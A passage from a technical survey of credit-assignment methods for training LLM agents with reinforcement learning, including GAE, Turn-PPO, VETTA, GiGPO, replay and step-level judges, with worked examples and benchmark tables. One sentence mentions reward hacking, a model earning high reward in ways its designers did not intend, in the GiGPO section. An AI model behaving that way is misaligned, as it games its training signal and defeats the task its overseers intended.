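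The final model trained on runs of four versions. On 100 new tasks, with 16 runs of eight versions each, its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed. The same base model reached 0.85 when trained to write a kernel in a single attempt, and 0.53 with no further training. Both trained models produced a correct kernel for 82% of tasks. When each wrote 128 separate first attempts and made no revisions, the model trained on single attempts was slightly ahead, at 0.70 against 0.65. Training on revisions therefore seems to have taught the model to revise, which is what the discounted credit was for. (The comparison also changed the training data, so the credit rule may not deserve all of the gain.)

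In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) report a small benefit from discounting when a 7B model solves maths problems by running Python code. The average success rate on two tests was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1 (no discounting). But the figures for γ = 1 are identical to those for a version without the partial credit that failed runs received at γ = 0.9, so the comparison appears to have changed both the discount and the partial credit. Without partial credit, discounting lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%. Runs also had at most three steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long delays.

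### Temporal-difference learning

A discount assigns credit by distance alone. A critic, which predicts the return from each situation, can give an action credit for improving the agent's prospects. The *temporal-difference error* compares the prediction before a step with the reward for the step plus the discounted prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With γ = 1 and a perfect critic, these errors would be the changes in the chance of success in the six-step table. A real critic makes mistakes, so it is risky to rely on a single pair of predictions. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) adds the errors from later steps, with weights that shrink as the delay grows:

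$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions. At λ = 0, the advantage depends only on any immediate reward and the predictions just before and after the step. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the actual discounted return minus the prediction just before the step.

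Take a run with two steps left. The agent makes a wrong edit, and the failure message reveals the bug. It then makes a correct edit, which ends the run with a reward of 1. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.70 before the wrong edit and 0.60 after it, because it fails to see how useful the message is. With γ = 0.9, the two errors are

$$\delta_1 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.60 - 0.70 = -0.16$$

$$\delta_2 = 1 - 0.60 = +0.40$$

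The correct edit's advantage is +0.40 for any λ because nothing follows that edit. The wrong edit's advantage is $-0.16 + 0.9 \times \lambda \times 0.40$. The last column shows what the wrong edit's advantage would have been if the second edit had failed and the run had ended with a reward of 0.

| λ | Wrong edit, run succeeds | Wrong edit, run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.43 |
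| 1 | +0.20 | −0.70 |

At λ = 0, the critic's mistake makes a useful failure look bad, however the run ends. At λ = 1, the success corrects this, but the advantage swings by 0.90 depending on the next step. A low λ therefore gives steady estimates that may be wrong, while a high λ gives noisy estimates that are right on average if the critic is. At λ = 1, they are right on average even if the critic is wrong, because its prediction serves only as a baseline.

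Lowering either γ or λ shrinks the influence of later steps. Lowering γ also changes the goal by making late success worth less, whereas lowering λ changes only how we estimate progress toward the goal.

A distant outcome can still affect the credit for early steps when λ is low, because the critic also learns. After this run, training raises the prediction for the situation that follows the wrong edit. If it rises from 0.60 to 0.80, the next time an agent gets the same message, the error at that step will be $0.9 \times 0.80 - 0.70 = +0.02$. Over repeated runs, this process, called temporal-difference learning, carries the effect of the good outcome back through the predictions one step at a time.

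### Critics for agents

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains language agents at two levels. A critic estimates the value of each complete message, and a second learning process uses that estimate to adjust the agent's choice of tokens. The critic therefore evaluates only a few messages, even when the agent writes thousands of tokens.

Later work often applied PPO's critic to every token across the whole run. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the critic's task harder, because it must learn to handle both the single tokens added within a response and the whole blocks of tool output that arrive between responses. γ and λ must also both stay at 1, because over thousands of tokens even a slight reduction leaves early tokens with almost no credit for the outcome, and training diverges.

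Turn-PPO makes one prediction per step, just before the model responds, and gives the whole response one advantage. This makes γ and λ usable again. Li and colleagues found that training on WebShop was stable with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. The table shows average rewards in WebShop and the box-pushing game Sokoban. "Collapsed" means training broke down.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | Turn-PPO |
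|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains over ordinary PPO are small in WebShop and larger in Sokoban. Better credit assignment may not explain all of them. PPO limits how far one update can change the model. Turn-PPO applies this limit to whole responses, so it blocks many more of the large changes that can destabilise training.

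*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) supports crediting whole steps. On search tasks with a 4B model, giving every token in a step the same advantage beat token-level PPO on all six measures. Dividing credit among the tokens within a step improved results further, which suggests that one advantage per step is too coarse. Performance fell when λ between steps was lowered to 0.60, where a temporal-difference error five steps later keeps at most 8% of its weight.

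Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine the two levels. Their critic makes one prediction before each response and another before each token. The step predictions use γ = λ = 0.95, and the token predictions use 1 for both. The method then subtracts the average token advantage within each response and adds what remains to the step's advantage:

$$A_{\text{token}}^{\text{final}} = A_{\text{step}} + \alpha\,(A_{\text{token}} - \text{mean of } A_{\text{token}} \text{ in the response})$$

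If a step has an advantage of 0.2 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the final values with α = 1 are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Their mean is still 0.2, so the token scores divide the step's credit among its tokens without changing the total. The results below are success rates for a 3B vision-language model in Sokoban, rewarded only for finishing, and a 7B model in ScienceWorld.

| Method | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
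|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 40.2% |
| PPO per token | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 52.2% |

Turn-PPO already achieved most of VETTA's improvement over GRPO. With 7B models, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO, and 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 75.2% for GiGPO. With 1.5B models, it led the best alternative by about six points on both benchmarks.

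Results depend heavily on how the step and token advantages are combined. In WebShop with the 1.5B model, adding them directly gave 55.0%, while subtracting the average first gave 72.8%. Using only step advantages, with a critic trained only on steps, gave 68.0%. The best weight α also varied by benchmark. Raising it from 1 to 3 increased WebShop success from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced ALFWorld success from 91.9% to 79.8%. Each figure comes from one trained model, so small differences may not appear again if training is repeated.

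Token credit in VETTA also depends entirely on the critic. When γ = λ = 1 and the reward comes only after the response is complete, every token in a response has the same actual return. Subtracting the average removes that return and leaves only differences in the critic's predictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these differences do not measure what would have happened with a different token.

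Critics used to take a lot of compute because they were often a second copy of the full model. VETTA uses only the first two of the model's 28 layers for its critic. In ALFWorld, this cut the time spent on the critic in each training update from 152 seconds to 20, and the agent did better than with the full critic. Critics can still be inaccurate, though. In the *GEM* experiments, step-level PPO got the best results on a long Sudoku task but did poorly on Minesweeper, where Liu and colleagues think the critic failed to learn accurate values.

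VETTA and Turn-PPO both discount future rewards and do well, which may seem to conflict with the AppWorld results. One possible reason is that their critics learn what return to expect at each stage, so an early step's credit doesn't depend on how its return compares with a late step's. But *VETTA* doesn't include a comparison with γ = 1, and discounting still favours short runs.

### When some actions take longer than others

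When delay is counted in steps, reading a file counts the same as training a neural network for an hour. The difference in duration matters when many copies of an agent work in parallel and the model learns from whichever actions finish first. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) describes this problem in an agent that writes programs to solve prediction tasks.

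In a fixed period $T$, the number of finished samples of action $x$ is roughly

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where $\pi(x \mid s)$ is the chance that the agent chooses it and $\Delta t_x$ is how long it takes. Suppose a worker chooses equally often between a one-minute program and a ten-minute program. By this estimate, an hour yields 30 samples of the first and three of the second. If both have the same positive advantage, the quick program gets ten times as much reinforcement.

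An agent can become biased toward speed even without a discount. In one text classification task, the agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65.

The remedy is to multiply each update by the action's duration:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Delta t_k \, A(s_k, a_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Thirty updates of weight 1 then have the same total weight as three updates of weight 10. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch average to avoid very large updates. They report that the agent stopped favouring fast programs and did better in the long run.

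The full system, built on the small Qwen2.5-3B, beat every larger model in the main comparison on 8 of 12 tasks. On average it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading 2024 model that was run inside a search program without further training. The system also gave partial credit for stages such as loading the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duration weighting. Even with duration weighting, three heavily weighted samples give a noisier estimate than thirty light ones, and if slow programs always hit the time limit, there are no successful samples to weight.

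## How can final outcomes show which action mattered?

Discounts and critics estimate an action's contribution only indirectly. A more direct method is *replay*, which means restoring the state before an action, trying a different action, continuing to the end, and comparing the success rates. Replay gives a working definition of what an action contributed, and it can also be used to check step scores that take less compute.

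### Replaying the wrong edit

At step 4 of the six-step run, the agent makes a wrong edit and learns from the failure message about a case it had not considered. Suppose we save the project and the agent's history just before that step. We start 150 copies from there with the wrong edit, and 120 of them succeed. In another 150 copies, the model chooses its own action at step 4, and 105 succeed. The wrong edit changed the success rate by 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10, so it was better than the model's usual choice at that point.

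The answer depends on the alternative. If a correct edit at step 4 leads to success 95% of the time, the wrong edit contributes −0.15 by comparison. It also depends on which model finishes the run, since a weaker one might not understand the failure message. Zhang therefore defines contribution only relative to a stated procedure:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same restored state}\right]$$

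$R(a)$ is the outcome reward when the run continues from action $a$, and $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated set of choices. The same model must finish the runs from both actions, and the same rule must score them. If replay restores everything that affects the outcome, the average difference in reward between the two sets of runs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$.

A precise estimate takes many runs. With 150 runs per action, a difference of 0.10 is only about twice its standard error, so judging this one step with moderate confidence takes 300 runs.

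### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used replay to train language models on maths problems, where the state is simply the text so far. To restore it, they give the model its own partial solution as a prompt. The model writes nine continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates $V$, the expected return at that point. A reasoning step's advantage is the change in this estimate:

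$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Training uses the continuations only to estimate $V$ and does not reinforce them. With nine continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.17, which is too large to judge a single step reliably. But the estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out over the many steps in training.

VinePPO changes only PPO's critic, so comparing the two shows the effect of replacing it. VinePPO reached higher accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7B model and up to five times as long with a 1.1B model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the 7B model and a third of the time with the 1.1B model.

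The team also tested the critic directly by sampling five possible next steps from the same point and measuring the true value of each with 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic picked the best step only slightly more often than chance. Yet it explained 70–90% of the variation in returns, which by the usual measure meant it was well trained. Perhaps it had mostly learned which problems were hard, and that does not help to compare two steps in the same solution.

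Most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success. In one example, a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always finished correctly after it.

Replay takes much more computation for agents. Nine continuations from every step of a 50-step run would add about 11,500 steps, equivalent to 230 more full runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* names irreversible actions and random feedback from the environment as further obstacles. An agent cannot unsend an email to try a different one, and a live website may have changed since the first attempt.

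### What a replay has to restore

Feeding a transcript back to an agent is a poor substitute for restoring its state. For example, pasting in a transcript that contains the words "tests fail" does not put the half-edited file back on disk. Zhang distinguishes between feeding back the text, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment from a saved copy. Of these, only restoring from a saved copy brings back files and running programs.

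Even when the state is only text, feeding it back to the model does not exactly reproduce the original situation. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the difference on GSM8K at tokens where the model's top two choices were nearly tied. Matteson forced each choice in turn and compared how often the continuations reached the right answer. Matteson ran this comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice from the internal state stored during the original run and once after feeding the text back.

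In the main configuration, the two passes from the stored state differed on whether a token's credit was positive, zero or negative in 15% of cases. When the text was fed back instead, the result differed from the first pass in 34% of cases. Across six configurations and three models, feeding the text back increased disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points.

The cause is rounding. The hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on which requests it processes together, and a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the continuations then diverge. When Matteson used software that fixes the order, all three passes gave identical results.

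This noise matters less for training than for diagnosis. Most disagreements were between zero and nonzero credit, and credit changed sign in at most about 6% of cases. The errors showed no clear direction, so averages over many tokens should be mostly reliable. Lists of "critical" tokens are less reliable. With one model, the list from stored states and the list from re-fed text shared only 34% of their combined tokens, while two lists from stored states shared 63%. These figures apply to near-tied tokens, where small errors matter most.

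### When logs cannot settle the question

Estimating an action's effect from logs of past runs would take far fewer resources, but Zhang proves that text logs may not be enough to tell whether the action helped or hurt, however many runs they cover.

Suppose a screenshot shows an agent one of two error messages, each half of the time, and the text log omits screenshots. The agent restarts the server after message 1 and clears the cache after message 2. Every run succeeds. Two explanations fit:

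- **Restarting is the better action.** It fixes both errors, while clearing the cache fixes only the second.
- **Clearing the cache is the better action.** It fixes both errors, while restarting fixes only the first.

| Action in every run | Success if restarting is better | Success if clearing is better |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 100% | 50% |
| Clear the cache | 50% | 100% |

Restarting the server has an effect of +0.5 under one explanation and −0.5 under the other. The logs would look the same either way, with the agent restarting the server in half of the runs, clearing the cache in the other half, and always succeeding. More logs would not help, because the agent never tries the action that would reveal the difference. Restoring a run with message 2 and replaying it with a server restart would quickly show which explanation is right.

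Estimates from logs therefore require that runs treated as being in the same state are alike in everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and that the agent sometimes tries each action in that state.

### Comparing steps taken from the same state

Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page or the same room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats in place of replay. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

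1. Run the agent several times on the same task (eight times in their experiments) and give each run its usual GRPO score.
2. Find the states that occur more than once, whether in different runs or within one.
3. For each step taken from such a state, calculate the discounted return.
4. Subtract the average return of all the steps taken from that state. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.
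5. Add the result to the score of the whole run.

The final advantage is

$$A = A_{\text{run}} + \omega A_{\text{step}}$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step comparison. Feng and colleagues use $\omega = 1$.

Take the four attempts at the bug from the GRPO example. Runs A, B and C all reach a state where the agent has just read the right file and has not yet changed any code. Run D never gets there. With γ = 0.9 and no division by the standard deviation, GiGPO gives these scores:

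| Run | Next action | Discounted return | Compared with the average | With the run's score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong edit, corrected later | 0.81 | +0.24 | +0.74 |
| B | Correct edit | 0.90 | +0.33 | +0.83 |
| C | Wrong edit, then submit | 0 | −0.57 | −1.07 |

In the step comparison, the wrong edit averages −0.17 and the correct one averages +0.33, so GiGPO ranks the correct edit higher. GRPO would have given the edits in runs A and B the same score.

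The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the edits in runs A and B receive different credit only because of discounting (γ < 1), which brings the bias toward short runs that hurt agents in AppWorld. Second, GiGPO scores an edit by the final result, so run C's edit is penalized because the agent then submitted despite seeing the same failure message as in run A.

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, three times each. The table shows average success rates for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

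| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

Removing either the step comparison or the whole-run score lowered success. The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training round.

ALFWorld suits this method because its agents revisit the same states. Fewer than 35% of the distinct states in a group of runs occurred only once. Early in training, many repeats came from agents stuck in loops. By round 140, most states occurred six to eight times, which suggests that all eight runs were following much the same path. Comparing the runs then reveals little, because few of them differ.

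Exact state matches are rarer in open-ended tasks, and if no state recurs, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. GiGPO also uses the outcome reward without checking it, so it does not prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want.

### Rare states and lucky actions

GiGPO learns nothing from a step whose state appears only once. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, compare each state with similar ones as well. Their method, ProxMO, measures similarity by the words that two states share, giving more weight to rare words. A step's baseline is a weighted average of the returns from all attempts at the task, including its own:

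$$B_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\text{sim}(i,j)/0.1}$$

A state with similarity 1 gets about seven times the weight of a state with similarity 0.8. The step's credit is its own return minus $B_i$.

ProxMO reduces the problem of rare states but does not remove it. The baseline includes the step's own return, so a state unlike any other is compared almost entirely with itself and gets a step credit near zero. The formula also compares only states at the same step number. Run A reaches the right file one step later than run B, so ProxMO would not match those two moments.

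In the ProxMO paper's tests, the 1.5B model succeeded on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.1% of WebShop tasks with ProxMO, compared with 85.2% and 62.3% with GiGPO. With the 7B model, the gains were 5.0 and 1.7 points. ProxMO also gives more weight to successes on hard tasks and less to failures on easy ones. With the published settings, this weighting changes a run's score by at most about 2%, so the comparison of similar states probably accounts for most of the gain.

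Comparisons can also mislead when the agent tries one action much more often than another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, call this "divergent anchor bias", where an anchor is a state that several runs share. In their example, seven runs take action X and six of them succeed, while one run takes action Y and succeeds. Ignoring discounts, GiGPO gives Y a step credit of +0.38, while X averages −0.05. But one success is weak evidence about Y, because even with a true success rate of 50%, Y would succeed on its only try half the time.

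This is more noise than bias, since an unlucky failure would push Y down instead. But it grows as the agent settles on certain actions and tries the others only occasionally. The share of anchors with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, and rewards swung widely toward the end.

The proposed repair, ECPO, first pulls each action's average return toward the average for the state:

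$$\tilde{\mu}_u = \frac{n_u \bar{G}_u + \kappa \mu}{n_u + \kappa}$$

$\bar{G}_u$ is the average return of action $u$ over $n_u$ samples, $\mu$ is the average return for the state, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly estimates are pulled toward $\mu$. With an illustrative $\kappa = 4$, Y's estimate falls from 1.00 to 0.90, and X's rises from 0.857 to 0.864.

ECPO then divides by the spread of these estimates, which would enlarge the small remaining gap again. It therefore also measures what share of the variation in returns comes from the choice of action. Here that share is only 2%, because almost all of the variation is among the runs that took X. ECPO multiplies the step credit by at most this share, so Y gets almost no bonus.

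With the 1.5B model, ECPO beat GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. The gains shrank to 1.1 and 2.3 points with the 7B model.

### Merging runs into a graph

Comparing actions at one state ignores information from other runs about what happens later. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress toward the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not. GRPO assigns the wrong credit to both kinds of step.

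*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges runs into a graph, with states as points and actions as the links between them. It merges two steps if they have the same recent history, action and result. Each merged step gets the average of its runs' GRPO scores. Steps that appear in only one run keep their original score.

In the bug example, runs B and C both start by running the tests and reading the right file. Their scores of +0.5 and −0.5 average to 0 for these shared steps. The correct edit in run B keeps +0.5 and the wrong edit in run C keeps −0.5, so the two runs now get different credit only where their actions differ. This is a clear improvement, but running the tests gets no credit even though it helped. The wrong edit in run A also keeps its +0.5, because SALT normally looks at the last three steps when it matches histories, and run A had already read the wrong file.

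With the 1.5B model, SALT raised GRPO from 81.8% to 85.2% on ALFWorld and from 72.2% to 74.7% on WebShop. These baselines are much higher than those in Feng and colleagues' GiGPO experiments. On WebShop, plain GRPO in the SALT experiments even scored higher than GiGPO did in the GiGPO experiments. PPO's ALFWorld score differed even more, at 83.5% in the SALT experiments and 54.4% in the GiGPO experiments. Differences in setup can therefore outweigh the effect of the credit method, so only comparisons within the same study are informative.

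Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, uses the graph to measure distance. For each state, it finds the shortest route to success, even if the route combines parts of different runs. A step that leads to state $s'$ earns

$$R = r_{\text{success}} \times \omega^{\,d(s') + c}$$

where $d(s')$ is the remaining distance, $c$ is the cost of the step, and $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the weight in GiGPO). A state with no known route to success gets a distance one greater than the longest in the graph. The method then compares the steps leaving each state, as GiGPO does, and adds the score for the whole run.

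Suppose each step adds 1 to the path length and $\omega = 0.9$. After the correct edit, success is one step away, so the edit earns 0.81. After the wrong edit, success is two steps away, because run A recovered from it, so the wrong edit earns 0.73 in both run A and run C. At the next state, run A's correction earns 0.81, while run C's submission does not lead to success and earns 0.53. GraphGPO thus assigns most of the blame for run C's failure to submitting broken code.

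This approach favors short routes, which may not be likely ones. If one run in eight recovered by a fluke, GraphGPO would treat the states along its path as close to success. Cheng and colleagues prove that the method prefers actions that shorten the remaining route, but their proof covers only cases where the same action always has the same result. Distance is also a poor measure of how much information an action provides. A test that rules out three wrong explanations may be valuable even if a luckier run succeeded without it.

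### Redistributing the final reward

Another approach trains a model to predict the result and gives each step credit for changing the prediction. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed this for reinforcement learning before LLM agents existed. Their predictor learns from finished runs to estimate the final return at every step. The credit for step $t$ is

$$c_t = \hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t-1}$$

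where $\hat{R}_t$ is the prediction after step $t$. If the predictions match the chances of success in the six-step table, running the tests earns +0.20 and the wrong edit earns +0.10.

These changes resemble temporal-difference errors with γ = 1, but RUDDER uses them as rewards in place of the single reward at the end. In each run, these new rewards plus the starting prediction add up to the original return, so each policy's expected return is unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore stay the same, even if the predictor divides the credit badly. A good division speeds up learning because the agent can receive the reward for an action without waiting for its consequences.

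The predictor can still miss the cause of a success. If the final state contains the message "all tests pass", the predictor can use that message alone to predict the result and may ignore the edit that made the tests pass. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the "explaining away" problem.

Later methods learned a reward for each step directly, requiring only that the rewards in a run add up to its return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that spreads the return evenly over all steps.

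Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, applied this idea to LLM agents. They first ran an agent many times on its training tasks. They then trained a second language model to give each step a contribution $\hat{c}_t$, minimizing the error

$$\left(\sum_t \hat{c}_t - R\right)^2$$

The running total is the predicted progress toward success, and each step's credit is the change in that total.

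As in the proof by Jia and colleagues, dividing the credit correctly depends on having runs that combine the same steps in different ways. If a step appears in every run, its share of the credit remains ambiguous. For example, every attempt at the bug ends with a submission, so the model could give submitting extra credit and take the same amount from another step that all the runs share.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and trained it with PPO. Each step's reward combined its estimated contribution with a bonus for an action that the environment could carry out. On new ALFWorld tasks, the results were:

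| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 73.9% |
| Bonus for valid actions, no progress estimate | 77.6% |
| Progress estimate, no bonus | 77.6% |
| Both | 79.1% |

A simple check that the action was valid helped as much as the learned estimate. Adding the estimate to that check gained another 1.5 points, or two of the 134 test tasks.

*T2SPO* (2026) estimates how far a new step is from the goal without training a separate scoring model. It stores past successful runs and gives them as examples to TabPFN, a ready-made prediction model, which makes the estimate. T2SPO's success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop exceed reported results for GRPO, although the GRPO results vary widely between studies.

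### Asking the model which steps mattered

In a long search, exact states rarely recur and progress is hard to predict. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify its own important steps, then checks those choices against other runs. The agent already has to summarize its history when the text grows too long, and in each summary it also cites the earlier steps that supplied key evidence.

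GRPO still determines the sign of the credit, and Self-Credit only scales its size. In a successful run, a cited step normally gets a moderate boost. The boost is larger if at least two successful runs, counting this one, cite a matching step and no failed run does. If a failed run also cites a matching step, the boost disappears. In a failed run, a cited step gets a larger penalty if at least two failed runs cite a matching step and no successful run does. Two searches match if they return largely the same documents.

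The method therefore combines the model's judgment with the comparison across runs that GiGPO and SALT use. Without the comparison, a model could earn the boost on every step by citing them all.

Yin and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. SUPO also summarizes the history but gives every step equal credit. ECHO lets the model choose which steps to keep in its history and credits those steps when a run succeeds.

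| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| ECHO | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |

SUPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO, because GRPO's agent had no summaries to help it with long histories. Self-Credit beat SUPO by 10.1 points with the larger model and 8.5 with the smaller one. The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over ECHO, averaged over three training runs, is about five questions.

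Both parts of the method helped. When the team cited random steps instead of the model's choices, accuracy fell to 38.6% for the larger model and 32.5% for the smaller. Removing the extra penalty for steps that recur in failed runs lowered accuracy more, to 34.9% and 26.5%. Without the penalty, the smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer.

GiGPO did poorly in some of these open-ended searches. On GAIA, a set of research questions, a small Gemma model scored 23.4% before training and 13.3% after training with GiGPO. It scored 34.3% with GRPO and 39.2% with Self-Credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 8B model took 38 steps per question when trained with Self-Credit but fewer than seven with GiGPO, so GiGPO may have trained it to stop searching too soon.

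Self-Credit cannot turn a reward into a penalty, so a useless step in a successful run still gets positive credit, even if no run cites it. The method also assumes that steps contribute independently to the result. Two searches may each be useless alone but identify the answer together, and comparing steps one at a time can miss this.

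## What do scores for single steps measure?

Replay takes a lot of compute and matching states are often rare, so many trainers score each step directly. The score may come from a program, a *judge* (a language model asked to grade the step) or a model trained to score steps. It may measure correctness (whether the action was right, given what the agent knew), progress (whether the task was closer to completion afterward) or contribution (whether a different action at the same point would have changed the result).

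These can differ for the same step. Suppose that 18 of the project's 20 tests pass at the start of the six-step bug fix, and the wrong edit breaks one more. The table uses the number of passing tests as a crude measure of progress. It measures contribution with the original example's invented changes in the chance of success, which compare each action with the model's usual choice.

| Step | Correct on what the agent knew? | Change in passing tests | Contribution |
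|---|---|---|---|
| Read the wrong file | Yes, if the bug report gave no clue | 0 | −0.05 |
| Run the tests | Yes | 0 | +0.20 |
| Read the right file | Yes | 0 | +0.05 |
| Make a wrong edit | No, unless it was a cheap way to test a guess | −1 | +0.10 |
| Make a correct edit | Yes | +3 | +0.15 |
| Submit | Yes | 0 | About 0 |

A correctness score rates running the tests and submitting as equally good. A score based on the number of passing tests gives all the credit to the correct edit. A contribution score is higher for running the tests than for submitting, and it is positive even for the wrong edit because that edit produces an informative failure message.

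A better measure of progress is how much a step changes the chance of success. Apart from luck, that change equals the action's contribution relative to the model's usual choice.

Zhang's survey warns against merging predictive value, plausibility, information gain and causal contribution into one quantity called "credit". It treats scores from judges and critics as proxies for causal contribution until someone checks them against replay or a similar test.

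### Automatic checks and rubrics

The simplest step scores need no model during training. A program can check whether a tool call was valid, or whether more acceptance checks pass than before, as in the AppWorld experiments of Ma and colleagues. These scores are consistent and take little compute, but they measure only what the designer thought to check.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, use a rubric, a list of conditions to check after each step. They wanted a score that works before an agent has had any success. In a sample of runs from a 1.5B model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. They found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs, but their standard was loose and could include an action that was merely valid.

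Before training, a language model writes the conditions for scoring steps in each type of task. A step earns credit for revealing relevant information (*evidence* conditions) and for completing required operations (*execution* conditions). It loses credit for malformed or impossible actions (*invalidity* conditions). Each category has a fixed total divided equally among its conditions, so adding conditions does not increase the total.

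The step's reward combines two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,r_t^{F} + \lambda\,r_t^{B}$$

$r_t^F$ counts every condition that the step meets, while $r_t^B$ counts only evidence and execution conditions that no earlier step in the run has met. The weight $\lambda$ is unrelated to the λ in generalized advantage estimation. If seeing the faulty function is worth 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, reading the file that contains it earns 0.25 the first time and 0.125 each time after that, so the agent still has some incentive to reread it.

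This score mostly tracks visible progress. The wrong edit earns credit for producing a failure message only if the rubric includes a condition for that, which is unlikely when all tasks of one type share a rubric.

Zhang and colleagues report that TRCA improved a 7B model's WebShop score by 6.0–12.6% over competing methods. On seven sets of search questions, the average improvement with a 3B model was 1.9–18.3%. With the 1.5B model, however, GraphGPO did better than TRCA on ALFWorld's simple pick-and-place tasks, scoring 97.8% against 95.9%.

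### Judges that know the correct actions

A judge can assess behavior that is hard to write a rule for, such as whether an agent misunderstood a customer. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on customer service tasks for a simulated shop. Their method, TARL, has GPT-4.1 read each finished conversation alongside the correct tool calls and give every step one of three scores:

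- −1 for a major error, such as canceling the wrong order. A run can have at most one.
- 0 for a minor problem that the agent later corrects, or for a consequence of the major error.
- 1 for a step without problems.

This score measures whether a step is correct, with some allowance for recovery. In the six-step run, the judge would probably give 0 to the wrong edit and 1 to the correct edit, to running the tests and to submitting.

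The table shows success rates on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. The last column counts a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all four attempts.

| Training | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| GRPO | 51.3% | 27.0% |
| GRPO with TARL | 53.9% | 30.4% |
| GRPO with TARL and maths problems | 57.4% | 33.9% |

TARL includes maths problems in training because they encourage the model to check its own reasoning. On their own, these problems did not noticeably improve GRPO's test results. TARL's gain is modest and depends on having the correct tool calls for every training task.

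### Process reward models for agents

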